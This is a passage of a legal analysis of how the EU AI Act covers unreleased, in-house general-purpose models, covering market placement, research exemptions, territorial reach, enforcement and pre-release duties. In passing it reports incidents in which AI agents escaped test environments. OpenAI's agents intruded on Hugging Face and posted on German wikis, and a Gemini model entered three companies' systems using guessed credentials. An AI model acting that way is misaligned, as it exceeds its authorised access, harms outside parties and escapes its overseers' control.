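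The exclusion is also some evidence that in-house use can count as market placement. If it never could, no model duties would apply to in-house use, and the legislators would have had nothing to exclude. A literal reader can answer that recitals sometimes state the obvious for reassurance, and that "in any case" sounds like reassurance.

A developer that relies on the exclusion takes a risk, however, because if a recital has too little weight to bring an internal model within the Act, it also has too little to exempt one. The developer would do better to argue from Article 2(1)(a) alone, without the exclusion.

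The Commission's guidelines turn the exclusion into an example of market placement. Let E stand for a process that is essential to a product or service for third parties, and R for one that affects the rights of natural persons. The recital and the guidelines then contain these two rules for internal processes:

- Recital 97: if neither E nor R holds, the duties for models do not apply.
- Guidelines: if E or R holds, the provider has placed the model on the market.

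The rule in the guidelines does not follow from the rule in the recital, because a model that falls outside the exclusion is within the Act only if some other rule brings it there. The Commission presumably takes that other rule from the definitions or from the passage on integration, but its example does not make clear which. The example also does not require the model to be part of a system, so it goes further than the integration argument.

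The European Commission gives nine examples of market placement. In eight of them, somebody outside the developer gains access to the model, for example through a programming interface, a public download, a copy on a customer's own computers or a chatbot on a website. The ninth is the use of a model in internal processes. The Commission adds that readers should interpret all the examples in line with the Blue Guide and assess each case separately, so a developer could argue that the ninth example conflicts with the general rule.

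The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that uses an unreleased model for an essential internal process can therefore expect the Commission to treat the model as placed on the market, and may have to go to court to challenge that.

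The European Commission does not seem to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) since that year. In May 2026 their official page listed only the version of 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly one year later. This is more likely a mistake than a new version, though the Commission may have revised them that summer.

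### Three internal uses

Suppose a developer with staff in the Union has a general-purpose model that it has never released, and has built the model into an internal tool. The table shows whether the Act's duties for models would apply to each of three uses of the tool. For the broad reading, it leaves aside the exclusion in recital 97.

| Use of the unreleased model | Literal reading | Broad reading | Integration with the exclusion |
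|---|---|---|---|
| Screening customers' accounts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing internal memos | No | Yes | No |
| Writing code for a released product | No | Yes | Probably |

**Screening accounts.** The company uses the model to look for fraud among its customers and suspends suspicious accounts. No customer uses the model, so on a literal reading the company has not placed it on the market. But the process affects natural persons, because the company examines their personal data and a wrongly suspended customer loses access to a service they may have paid for. Fraud control may also be essential to the service, and a process that ends with suspending customers' accounts may not even be "purely internal".

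The company could have an employee check every suspicious account and argue that the employee, not the model, makes the decision. This would not be enough under the Commission's wording, because the *process* must affect people's rights, and it still leads to suspensions. The company would have a better argument if all its customers were firms, since the recital protects only natural persons, but even firms' accounts usually contain data about the people who use them. The Commission could test its position in court more safely on this use than on the other two.

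One internal use is summarising meetings and drafting memos between staff. The broad reading would treat even this as market placement, because the staff work for a business. Under the integration argument, the exclusion applies because nobody outside the company needs the memos and they do not affect anyone's rights. The example in the Commission's guidelines does not fit this use.

Whether the exclusion applies can depend on what the memos contain. Employees are natural persons too, and neither the recital nor the guidelines limit the test to outsiders. If managers ask the model to assess their staff and use its memos to decide on dismissals, the process affects the employees' rights. There must be some lower limit, however, because almost any memo mentions somebody by name, and if that were enough, the exclusion would almost never apply.

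The memo case also shows that the exclusion depends on how a company uses its model, even though systemic risk comes largely from what the model can do. A model that can plan cyberattacks is just as attractive to a thief when staff use it only for memos. Under any reading but the broadest, a developer could therefore hold one of the most capable models in the world and have no duties for it, as long as its staff used it only for minor office work.

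**Writing product code.** The company's engineers use the model to write part of a program that customers already use. The program is on the market but does not contain the model, so a literal reader would again conclude that the model has not been placed on the market. Under the integration argument, the answer depends on whether this coding process is essential for providing the program.

In both the recital and the guidelines, "essential" describes the process, not the model used in it. Nobody can provide a program without writing its code, so on this reading the exclusion does not apply, even if the company's engineers could easily write the code themselves or use an older model that is already on sale.

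The company could still object that it cannot provide a program for long without paying its staff or keeping accounts, and that if every such process is essential, the exclusion covers very little. The Commission would need some measure of how directly a process contributes to the product. Code that customers run is about as direct a contribution as a process can make, so this case would probably meet any sensible measure, while payroll would not.

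Since a provider places a model on the market only once, a single qualifying use is enough to do so. If the company starts using its memo-writing model to write product code, the duties begin that day on the Commission's view, and the company cannot undo the placement by moving the model back to memos. It is less certain whether using the model to write code for training its successor counts as placement. The company does not yet provide the successor to anyone, so the process may not be essential to any existing product, and the company can also invoke the Act's exemptions for research.

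## The exemptions for research and development

A developer that uses an unreleased model to write training code for its successor can invoke three provisions of the AI Act. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) limit the scope of the whole Act, and Article 3(63) contains an exception within the definition of a general-purpose model.

| Provision | What is exempt | From when | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | A model or system built and put into service only for scientific research, and its output | First use (Article 2(8) covers the work before that) | No fixed end |
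| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development work on a model or system | The start of the work | Market placement or putting into service, whichever comes first |
| Article 3(63) | A model used for research, development or prototyping, which does not count as a general-purpose model | The first such use | Market placement |

The AI Omnibus left the wording of Article 2(6) as it was, according to a marked-up text of the Act from Osborne Clarke (2026).

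Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the exemptions fit actual AI research poorly. They suspect that the legislators gave research practice little thought, since nobody reviewed the Act's impact on academic research and critics complained that the early drafts had no research exemptions. They worry mainly that scientists who publish a model may become providers. The wording of the exemptions also determines how much in-house research a company can keep outside the Act.

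### Work on a model and work done with it

Article 2(8) exempts work *on* a model or system. Before deployment, that work usually consists of planning, experiments, training a base model and improving it, for instance by fine-tuning. Pistillo finds it unclear whether the exemption covers all of these stages. It is much clearer that the exemption ends for a system once the developer puts it into service by giving it to staff for their work. Recital 25 confirms that a system resulting from exempt research must comply with the Act once the developer puts it into service.

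Automated AI research complicates this because it involves two models. Suppose staff use model A to train model B. Article 2(8) covers the work on B, which is not yet in use, but A is already in service. The developer can argue that everything staff do with A is development work on B and is therefore covered too. Recital 25 comes close to ruling out this argument because, apart from systems built solely for scientific research, it keeps "any other AI system" used for research and development subject to the Act.

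Model A may itself be unfinished. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can use a system for real work while refining it and gathering data for improvements. Article 2(8) would then cover the refinement but not the use. That distinction is hard to apply to something like the Claude Opus 4.6 snapshots, which Anthropic's staff used while training continued.

The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this as temporary testing outside the laboratory to gather data and check conformity. A provider that tests a high-risk system this way must either draw up a test plan and meet other conditions, or test within a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment supervised by an authority.

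This limit probably does not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment. The Act's definition covers testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face. The Commission official who said that the rules apply once a model escapes would therefore probably need a different legal basis.

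### The exception for general-purpose models

The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 narrows this exception to models used for the *sole* purpose of such activities. Neither text requires the research to be scientific, so research for a product qualifies. This makes the exception more useful to a commercial developer than Article 2(6), which covers only scientific research and development.

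The exception also doesn't end when a developer puts a system into service. On a literal reading of "placing on the market", a model that never leaves the company can stay within the exception permanently. But if building the model into an internal system counts as market placement, as recital 97 suggests, the exception ends when staff start using that system.

A developer could use this to argue against the integration route. If connecting a model to even a simple program ended the exception, a model could almost never be "used for research" within the meaning of Article 3(63). The Commission could reply that the exception would still cover models that a company trains, tests and compares without giving them to staff as tools. That reply works well for "development" and "prototyping" but less well for "research", which in ordinary language includes research done with a model as well as research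 on it.

Wernick and Meding doubt that Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply to general-purpose models. Both provisions mention "AI models" without specifying whether this includes general-purpose ones, and they think the rest of the Act suggests that these models have separate exceptions. If they are right, a developer could rely on Article 2(6) for a research system but not for the general-purpose model inside it. Pistillo applies both provisions to general-purpose models. This is the more natural reading, since a general-purpose AI model is an AI model.

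### "Specifically", "sole purpose" and "scientific"

Article 2(6) is the only one of these provisions that clearly exempts a system after staff have begun to use it. It covers only AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

Pistillo takes "specifically" to mean that the developer must have built the model or system for research from the start, so a company could not claim the exemption by assigning an existing general model to its research team. Recital 109 seems broader. It exempts people who "develop *or* use" models for scientific research from the duties for general-purpose models, which suggests that use alone would be enough. Pistillo rejects this reading because a recital cannot override an article.

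That objection is awkward for anyone who also relies on recital 97 to bring internal models within the Act. They must argue that recital 97 only explains an undefined term, while recital 109 contradicts an express condition. The distinction is defensible, but a developer's lawyer would attack it, and could add that recital 109 need not contradict Article 2(6) because the recital concerns the duties for general-purpose models and the article concerns the scope of the Act.

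The article also bears on the dispute over market placement. It exempts AI models "put into service" for research, although the Act defines putting into service only for systems. If in-house use could never bring a model within the Act, there would be little reason to exempt models used in-house for research. This supports the Commission's position, though perhaps only slightly, because the Act uses "model" and "system" inconsistently elsewhere.

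**Sole purpose.** A system with a second purpose loses the exemption. Wernick and Meding conclude that a system does not qualify if it may also serve product-oriented research, and they warn that scientists often cannot foresee when a project will become product-oriented, especially in partnerships with companies. The exemption also mentions only putting into service, so they think it may not cover a researcher who uploads a model for others to download.

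The exemption's reach is less clear if a system's purpose changes later. A company might build a system for pure research, use it for a year and then assign it to product work. The better reading is that putting into service means first use for an *intended purpose*, so a new purpose may bring a new first use and end the exemption. The company could argue that the exemption depends only on why it developed the system and first put it into service, but on that reading a year of research would exempt the system permanently.

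**Scientific.** This word causes most of the difficulty, and the Act does not define it. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, testing and development, which is exempt only until the system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo infers that research is scientific under Article 2(6) if it is not product-oriented. This gives the recital's contrast some effect, but the Act does not define "product-oriented" either. Pistillo also allows that "scientific research" may refer to scientific projects more broadly and not to research on AI.

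Whether an exemption applies does not depend on who does the research. Research units at Google and Meta do work that resembles university research, and according to Wernick and Meding, some commentators accept that a unit such as Google Health could sometimes qualify. But they oppose reading the exemptions too generously for companies.

### The comparison with chemicals law

Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, to clarify what "scientific" means. REACH also distinguishes scientific research from product and process research, and exempts scientific research from some of its duties. It defines scientific research and development as scientific experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, involving less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process research is scientific development related to developing a product or further developing a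 substance.

In its guidance, the European Chemicals Agency gives laboratory experiments and routine quality control at laboratory scale as examples of scientific research, and scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or a full-scale factory as an example of product research. "Controlled conditions" means that measures are in place to limit the exposure of people and the environment, for instance by giving only qualified staff access to the substance and collecting the waste.

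Pistillo takes two criteria from this:

- **Scale:** scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and at laboratory scale.
- **Purpose:** scientific research does not aim to improve or scale up AI capabilities, products or the training process.

Model organisms meet both criteria. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. In one experiment, researchers gave models a hidden backdoor, then applied safety training and checked whether the backdoor survived. By contrast, Pistillo considers research product-oriented when it makes better use of graphics processors or develops new training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems.

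The scale criterion transfers badly to AI, which has no obvious equivalent of the tonne. A limit on training compute would depend on a model's size, not on how well its developer contains it. Large projects can also be purely scientific rather than product development. Pistillo mentions the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where a collaboration of about 3,000 authors announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. The requirement of controlled conditions is more useful, because a model that can reach the internet exposes outsiders to its faults whatever its size.

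The purpose criterion has a different weakness because scientific research can later prove useful for products. A team may publish a general theory of how models learn, and its employer may later use that theory to build its next product. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that devises a new learning method, which its developer then adopts for future models. If possible usefulness for products made research product-oriented, hardly any research at an AI company would count as scientific. A regulator would do better to ask what the developer was trying to achieve when it built the system and put it into service.

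### The broader notion in data protection law

By contrast, recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, and it does not mention scale. Under this interpretation, work on a better training method could be scientific even if a company paid for it and hoped to profit.

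Michèle Finck made the comparison with the GDPR in her 2025 *GRUR International* article, *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*. Pistillo cites the article for this comparison and for the point that the AI Act does not exempt every system used for research. The two points have opposite effects on the exemption's scope, because a broad meaning of "scientific" would widen it, while "specifically" and "sole purpose" keep it narrow.

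On 16 April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on scientific research and opened them for consultation until 25 June (Ravia and Hammer, *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*, 2026). The EDPB (2026) reserves the special rules for research that is "genuinely scientific" and gives six indicative factors: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable and transparent results, independent researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and a potential scientific contribution (The Legal 500, *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law*, 2026).

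Commercial interests do not disqualify research under these guidelines, but the EDPB expects results to be open to scrutiny, normally through peer review, with allowance for trade secrets. A company that uses an AI system to improve its next model and tells nobody how would have trouble meeting this expectation. It would also need to show that it aims to add to general knowledge, not only its own. So even the GDPR's broad notion of research might not cover much of the automated research that companies do in private.

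The GDPR and the AI Act treat research differently, which is a further reason not to borrow the GDPR's notion of research wholesale. The GDPR relaxes some rules for research, such as limits on how long data may be kept, subject to safeguards, but it still applies. Article 2(6) of the AI Act removes a system from the Act entirely, so a legislator has more reason to be careful about defining research broadly.

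Freedom of science is a fundamental right in the EU, and the EU treaties make stronger research a Union objective. Both points support a broad reading of "scientific". They do much less to show that a company developing a product meets the "sole purpose" condition, since the company is also pursuing something other than science.

### Automated AI research under the exemptions

The Act has no specific exemption for automated AI research, so its legal status depends on the model, the system and the purpose.

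Interpretability research tries to explain a model's internal computations. Pistillo describes a case in which OpenAI trained models similar to the long-outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero to make the computations easier to separate. A model trained only for such experiments qualifies for the exemption in Article 2(6) under both REACH criteria, and most likely under the GDPR's notion of scientific research too. If researchers only study the model and never use it as a tool, Article 2(8) also covers the work, and they need not show that it is scientific.

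A developer might run the same experiments on a purpose-built model as large as its best product. The comparison with REACH makes it doubtful that the exemption covers work at that scale, but the purpose is the same, and if a project as large as CERN can be scientific, so can a large interpretability project. The exemption should still apply if scientific research remains the model's only purpose, though a regulator would have good reason to check how the company isolates the model. Under a narrower reading, in which "scientific research" does not include research on AI, even the small model would fall outside the exemption in Article 2(6).

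**A general model that tunes training runs for the next product.** This case falls most clearly outside the exemption in Article 2(6), because the developer did not build the model specifically for science and the work serves a product. Kwon and Casper also conclude that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. The GDPR's notion of scientific research might help the developer satisfy the term "scientific", but not "specifically" or "sole purpose". Article 2(8) exempts the development of the next product, but not the model already in use.

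The remaining exemption is in Article 3(63). Read literally, it covers a model that the developer uses only for research and development, because the model has never been on the market. Under the integration argument, the exemption ends once staff start using the system built around the model, though the developer could still argue that the process is purely internal.

The case is harder if the company trains a model specifically to do AI research and uses it for nothing else. The word "specifically" then doesn't rule out the exemption, and the outcome depends on whether improving future models is science or product development. Under recital 25 and REACH, it is product development if the future models are products. Under the GDPR's notion of scientific research, it could be science, at least if the company shares its results.

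OpenAI's internal-only prototype, which its staff used for research, may be close to this case. But a model can stay in-house permanently and still serve a product, so the lack of a release plan would not be enough to qualify for the exemption in Article 2(6).

**A general model inside a research-only system.** Suppose a developer builds a general-purpose model into a system that only runs experiments in basic biology. The system meets the conditions of Article 2(6), but the model does not, because the developer built it for many purposes. The article exempts "AI systems *or* AI models", and Pistillo suggests in a footnote that it might be enough for one of them to meet the conditions, but notes that another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view.

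It is better to judge the model and the system separately. If the system's exemption extended to the model, a developer could remove its most capable model from the Act by putting it into a narrow research tool, even if other teams were using the model for products. But the model may still fall outside the Act if the research system is its only use. The integration argument depends on the developer putting a system into service, and it would be odd if putting an exempt system into service triggered duties for the model. The exception in Article 3(63) would also cover the model until it was placed on the market. The model would therefore probably stay outside the Act until the developer released it or built it into another system, such as a coding assistant for product teams.

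### Evidence of purpose

A developer's statement of purpose is weak evidence. Wernick and Meding advise researchers who publish a model to state that it is solely for scientific research and to limit access accordingly, but warn companies not to rely on such disclaimers to avoid duties for products they intend to sell. Statements made after an incident deserve particular caution, as OpenAI's changing description of its prototype shows.

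Records from before the model's first use would be more reliable. A regulator could test whether the developer built a model specifically for research by asking for the training plan, the internal request for computing power and the reasons for choosing the training data. It could test whether research is the only purpose by asking for usage logs and a list of the teams and systems with access to the model, where even one connection to a product team's tools would be more informative than any policy document.

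A regulator could use the EDPB's factors to decide what to ask about the science, although the factors have no legal force under the AI Act. It could request the hypothesis or research objective, the experimental plan, the names of those who chose the research questions, and any plans to publish. Under the guidelines, research that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific, and an organisation whose research does not meet one must justify why it still qualifies. The same approach would suit Article 2(6), because the developer holds the evidence and wants the exemption.

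The regulator could also trace how the results were used. The claim of a sole scientific purpose is hard to believe if code written by a "research-only" system goes straight into the training process of a commercial model, but much more credible if the company published a finding a year before its product team adopted it, since any competitor could have done the same.

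## The territorial link when the model runs outside the Union

The research exemptions matter only if the Act covers the developer. Most frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are American, and they train and use their models mainly outside the EU.

A developer's nationality does not settle the matter, because Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers wherever they are established. The Act instead requires a connection between the Union and the system or model, which differs from one provision to the next:

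- Putting a system into service (Article 2(1)(a)) requires use in the Union, which can be the provider's own.
- Placing a system or model on the market (also Article 2(1)(a)) requires supply on the Union market.
- Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers of systems that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union".
- Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers in third countries if people in the Union use their system's output.

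Market placement is the only link to the Union that applies directly to general-purpose models. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* treats it as a condition for every provider of such a model, European or not. Articles 2(1)(b) and 2(1)(c) mention only systems. A developer's in-house system can therefore fall within the Act through a link to the Union even if the model it uses does not.

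### One developer, four steps

Suppose a company in California builds an unreleased general-purpose model into an internal system for research and coding. At first only its Californian staff use the system. The company then gives its staff in Dublin or Paris access, later sends them the system's research output, and finally sells a product in the EU that the system helped to build. The table shows what each step adds on its own.

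| Step | Is the system covered? | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Use only in California | Very probably not | Very probably not, unless the use affects people in the Union |
| Access for staff in Dublin or Paris | Very probably, under Articles 2(1)(a) and 2(1)(b) | Disputed, through recital 97 |
| Research output sent to these staff | Probably, under Article 2(1)(c) | No new route |
| Sale in the EU of a product built with the system | Possibly, under Article 2(1)(c) | Only on the Commission's reading |

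### Use only in California

As long as everyone who uses the system and its output works in California, the Act very probably does not apply under Article 2, even if the model is well above the threshold for systemic risk and does much of the company's research. The company has not supplied the system for use in the Union or the model for use on the Union market. Its subsidiary in Dublin is established in the Union, but it is not a deployer because it has no access to the system.

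The answer may change if the Californian staff use the system on Europeans, for example to screen customers' accounts and suspend a customer in Lyon. The Commission's example of internal processes that affect people's rights in the Union does not require the processes to run there. The company could object that it has not supplied the *model* in the Union, since only a decision about an account has reached Lyon.

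### Access for staff in Dublin or Paris

This is the strongest link of the four, because the company now supplies the system for its own use in the Union. Earlier use in California does not change this, because under the Blue Guide, which Pistillo quotes on this point, putting into service takes place at the first use "within the Union".

Pistillo adds that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". The company might argue that the system runs on servers in California and that its Dublin staff merely send requests there. This argument is weak because the Commission's examples of market placement, as Freshfields lists them, include access through a programming interface or a cloud service, and in both cases the customer may be far from the servers. If remote access is enough to supply a customer in the Union, it should also be enough for an employee.

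The company has to supply the system *for* use in the Union. If it meant the system for its Californian office, it did not do so merely because an engineer from that office logged in from a hotel in Paris. This argument would be much harder to make if the engineer regularly worked remotely from Paris with the company's approval.

Article 2(1)(b) probably applies as well, though it is less obvious who the deployer is. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's technical staff in the EU could qualify as deployers if they use an internal coding agent based overseas. The definition, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, includes natural persons, but a deployer must use the system "under its authority", and employees normally work under their employer's. The Dublin subsidiary is therefore the better candidate. The question has little practical effect, because a deployer has few duties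 for a system that is not high-risk.

If the Dublin office is a separate company, the Californian parent has also supplied the system to another legal person. This weakens the objection that a developer cannot "supply" itself, and so supports the broad reading of market placement, which would also cover the model. The parent could answer that a corporate group is a single organisation and that access within it is still internal.

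Otherwise the model is covered only through recital 97, and that route has the same weaknesses as for a European developer.

The company can avoid the territorial link by denying its European staff access to the model. The Commission's guidelines allow a similar exclusion for models that other companies build into their products. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, if a developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU, a company that brings the model into the Union inside its own system becomes the provider instead. When the model is used in-house, no second company takes over the provider's duties.

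### Research output sent to the Union

The company might keep the system in California and send only its results to Paris, where engineers use them to change a training run. Pistillo gives nearly the same example for Article 2(1)(c). Recital 12 describes output as including predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and does not distinguish between internal and external systems. A research report or code is content, so the wording fits this case well.

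Recital 22 explains why the AI Act covers AI systems whose output is used in the Union. The European Commission's online text of the recital gives the example of a company in the Union that contracts a company abroad for work that a high-risk AI system will perform. The foreign company can process data from the Union on its own system and send back the output without the system being placed on the market, put into service or used in the Union. The recital's stated aim, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), is to prevent circumvention and protect people in the Union.

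The recital covers output that is "intended to be used" in the Union, whereas the article requires only that it "is used" there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) calls this difference slight but material. It would matter for the messages that OpenAI's agents left on German wiki sites, since OpenAI did not intend anyone to use them in Germany, but not for results that a company sends to its own office. Even under the article's wider wording, somebody in the Union would have to use the messages, and their presence on a German site may not count as use.

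A company could also have a person handle the system's output before it reaches Paris. *Red Teaming AI Policy* suggests that a human decision-maker makes it less certain that the output used in the EU comes from an AI system. This argument should fail if a Californian researcher forwards the system's report unchanged, but it is fairly strong if the researcher reads several reports, runs more experiments and writes a memo with different conclusions. Most real cases would fall between these two, and the supervisor would need drafts and logs to judge them.

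Article 2(1)(c) would achieve little here even if it clearly applied. A provider, by definition, must have placed a system on the market or put it into service, and the Californian company has done neither in the Union. The company is certainly a deployer, because that term requires only use, but deployers have few duties.

Article 2(1)(c) also covers only the AI system, not the underlying model. Recital 97 would extend the duties to the model only if the company had put the system into service, but Article 2(1)(c) matters most when it has not done so. A system built and used solely for scientific research stays exempt even if its results are sent to Paris, because Article 2(6) exempts such systems "including their output".

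### A product built with the model

In the last case, the company sells a program in the EU, and its in-house system wrote much of the code. Article 2(1)(c), read literally, applies again because the code is output of the system and customers in the Union run it. The company intended this use, so it also fits the wording of recital 22.

But this reading would make any foreign firm whose programmers use an AI assistant a deployer under the Act as soon as it sold its software in Europe. A court might accept this breadth, because the firm would still have few duties unless the use was high-risk. Or it might decide that customers use the finished program and not the output of an AI system, because engineers have selected and tested the AI's code and combined it with other code. *Red Teaming AI Policy* supports the second view to the extent that people made the decisions.

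The connection is weaker still if the product is a new model that the old one helped to train. The old model produced training code, which the company used in California. Customers in the Union use the new model. The company has duties for that model when it places it on the market, but these do not automatically extend to the old one.

For the old model, the Commission could rely on its example of internal processes that are essential for a product or service. A developer's lawyer would compare the model to a machine tool. A manufacturer that uses a robot to build cars in Ohio and sells them in Germany has placed the cars on the Union market, but not the robot. The Commission's example isn't a firm basis for jurisdiction over a model that nobody in the Union can use.

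### Whether effects in the Union are enough

A model used only in California could still cause damage in Europe, for instance by escaping from a test and breaking into a company's servers. Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing credentials it treated as within the test's scope. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. A Commission official said that the rules apply once an escaped model affects the EU market, which amounts to a test based on effects.

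EU competition law already has a territorial link for conduct outside the Union. In 2009 the Commission fined the American chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for trying to exclude its competitor AMD from the market. The case included agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, about processors for delivery in China. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over these agreements because Intel had not carried them out in Europe and their effects there were negligible.

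The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *Intel v Commission* (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)*, 2017). Before that ruling, EU competition law had two tests for conduct abroad (Linklaters, 2017). The implementation test is whether a company carried out the conduct in the Union. The qualified-effects test, from the merger case *Gencor*, is whether the conduct would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect there.

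Intel argued that only the implementation test was valid. The Court upheld the effects test as well, and held that probable effects are enough to meet its foreseeability requirement. It also considered Intel's conduct as a whole, because the agreements with Lenovo were part of a strategy to keep notebooks with AMD processors off the market, including in Europe. Judging each agreement separately would have led to an "artificial fragmentation" of that strategy. In *CJEU mandates effects-based assessment of loyalty rebates under Article 102 TFEU*, Bird & Bird notes that the Court had never confirmed the effects test before, and says it would have expected more guidance on how to apply it.

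Some incidents with AI models might pass this test. After the summer of 2026, a developer could hardly claim that a model's escape from a badly isolated test was unforeseeable. A break-in at a large European company would probably have immediate and substantial effects, but the misuse of the German wikis, which caused no measurable harm, probably would not. The effect of internal research on a product released a year later would be hard to call immediate.

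Passing the test would still not bring a developer under the AI Act. The Court began with the competition rules in the EU treaties, which prohibit restrictions of competition "within the internal market", so an effect in the Union is part of what those rules prohibit. The AI Act's scope clause lists the people the Act covers and the connections it requires, and damage in the Union is not among those connections.

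The Court used the effects test to decide whether public international law allowed the EU to apply its competition rules to conduct abroad. The test could likewise help the EU defend a law that expressly covered foreign models with serious effects in Europe, but it cannot add a provision that the legislators left out. They considered effects from abroad and chose a narrow rule that covers the output of systems but not models. A general effects test would make that rule nearly pointless and would extend the law to models.

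The Commission can still use *Intel* as an aid to interpreting the Act. The Court wanted to stop companies from evading the law by choosing where to conclude an agreement, and recital 22 has a similar purpose. If the Californian company divided its work so that no single step met the Act's conditions, the Commission could ask a court to look at the arrangement as a whole. That might settle whether staff in Paris were really using the system through colleagues in California. This approach would not help if nobody in the Union had used the system, its output or the model.

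### Enforcement against a foreign developer

Even a clear duty is hard to enforce against a company with no office in the Union. Article 54 therefore requires providers outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative before placing a general-purpose model on the Union market. The representative is a person or company in the Union that has accepted a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations under the Act. The AI Office can send questions to the representative, who is also subject to the Act under Article 2(1)(f) (reproduced by Better Regulation).

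The arrangement is circular for internal models because the duty to appoint a representative depends on market placement. A developer that denies having placed its in-house model on the market will also deny that it needs a representative for it. It may already have one for the models it sells, but that representative has no obvious duty to keep documents on a model the developer considers outside the Act.

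The Commission's practical leverage comes mostly from those other models. According to an Associated Press report published by KIRO 7, the Commission can fine companies that break the Act or cut off their access to the EU market. A developer with many European customers therefore has good reason to answer the Commission's questions, even about a model it thinks the Act does not cover. This may be partly why OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission of their incidents before going public.

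This hold is more commercial than legal. The Commission can demand information from model providers to check that they comply with the duties for general-purpose models, as Mondaq explains, so it would have to connect any question about an internal model to one of those duties. It could ask, for example, whether the internal model had helped to evaluate a model on sale. It could not withdraw a compliant product from the market just because the developer refused to discuss another model.

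Anthropic's Mythos model shows how limited the Union's hold on a model can be. The Decoder reported that in May 2026, while the Commission was still discussing access, selected technology partners and security companies were already using the model and the British AI Security Institute had tested it directly. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, so it might have more success getting access today, at least to a model on the Union market.

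Using those powers also has political consequences. Soares reported in July 2026 that when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission would take a considerable risk if it fined an American developer over a model used only in America, based on a reading of the AI Act that no court has confirmed.

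The Commission has hardly any leverage over a developer that sells nothing in the EU. There is no product to withdraw and no representative to question, and if the company has no assets in the Union, the Commission would need a foreign court's help to collect a fine. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. A company that plans to enter the European market later may still cooperate to avoid trouble then, but one that uses its best model only for its own research may have no such plans.

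## Duties that reach back before a model is released

A developer that plans to sell a model in the Union cannot argue that the AI Act will never cover that model, but it may ask which duties apply during the months of training and internal use before release. The answer does not settle whether the Act covers a model that stays in-house permanently.

Even for a model with a planned release, the texts conflict on when duties begin. Recital 97 applies the obligations "once" a model is on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts development work before that point. But Article 52 can require a developer to notify the Commission before training starts, and Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The notification duty would have almost no effect if Article 2(8) overrode it, so the specific rules on notification and systemic risk should prevail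 over the general exemption.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support this view. They date a model's lifecycle from the start of the "large pre-training run", the training on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs before then do not start the lifecycle, but everything the developer does to the model after that point is part of it. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission official's statement, after the Hugging Face intrusion, that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing.

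According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, lifecycle duties apply from the start of pre-training "once a model qualifies" as a general-purpose model. But Article 3(63) excludes from that category models that a developer uses for research or development before market placement. The Commission must therefore argue either that a later release makes the model a general-purpose model for the earlier period too, or that the exclusion does not cover a model its developer intends to sell. The first argument would let the AI Office enforce the early duties only after release, while the second would let it act while the model is still in-house.

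### One model from plan to later versions

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code of Practice plans a model that will take 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It trains the model at a constant rate for 80 days and releases it in the Union in July 2027. The duties and deadlines in this example follow the Code and the Commission's reading of the Act.

| Date | Event | Under the Act | Under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
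| 15 December 2026 | The developer allocates computing power and estimates the total | Notify the Commission by 29 December | Confirm a safety framework within four weeks of notifying |
| 11 January 2027 | The large pre-training run starts | The lifecycle begins | Run lighter evaluations at chosen points |
| 31 January 2027 | Training passes 10^25 FLOP | The model enters the systemic-risk tier | Continue the evaluations |
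| 12 April 2027 | Staff start using a checkpoint, a copy saved during development | Continue to assess and mitigate risk | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| 1 July 2027 | The developer releases the model | Have the documentation and training summary ready | Complete a full risk assessment and submit a Model Report |
| 1 October 2027 | A new version gets more tools | Update the documentation | If the change is material, update the report before release |

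### Planning and training

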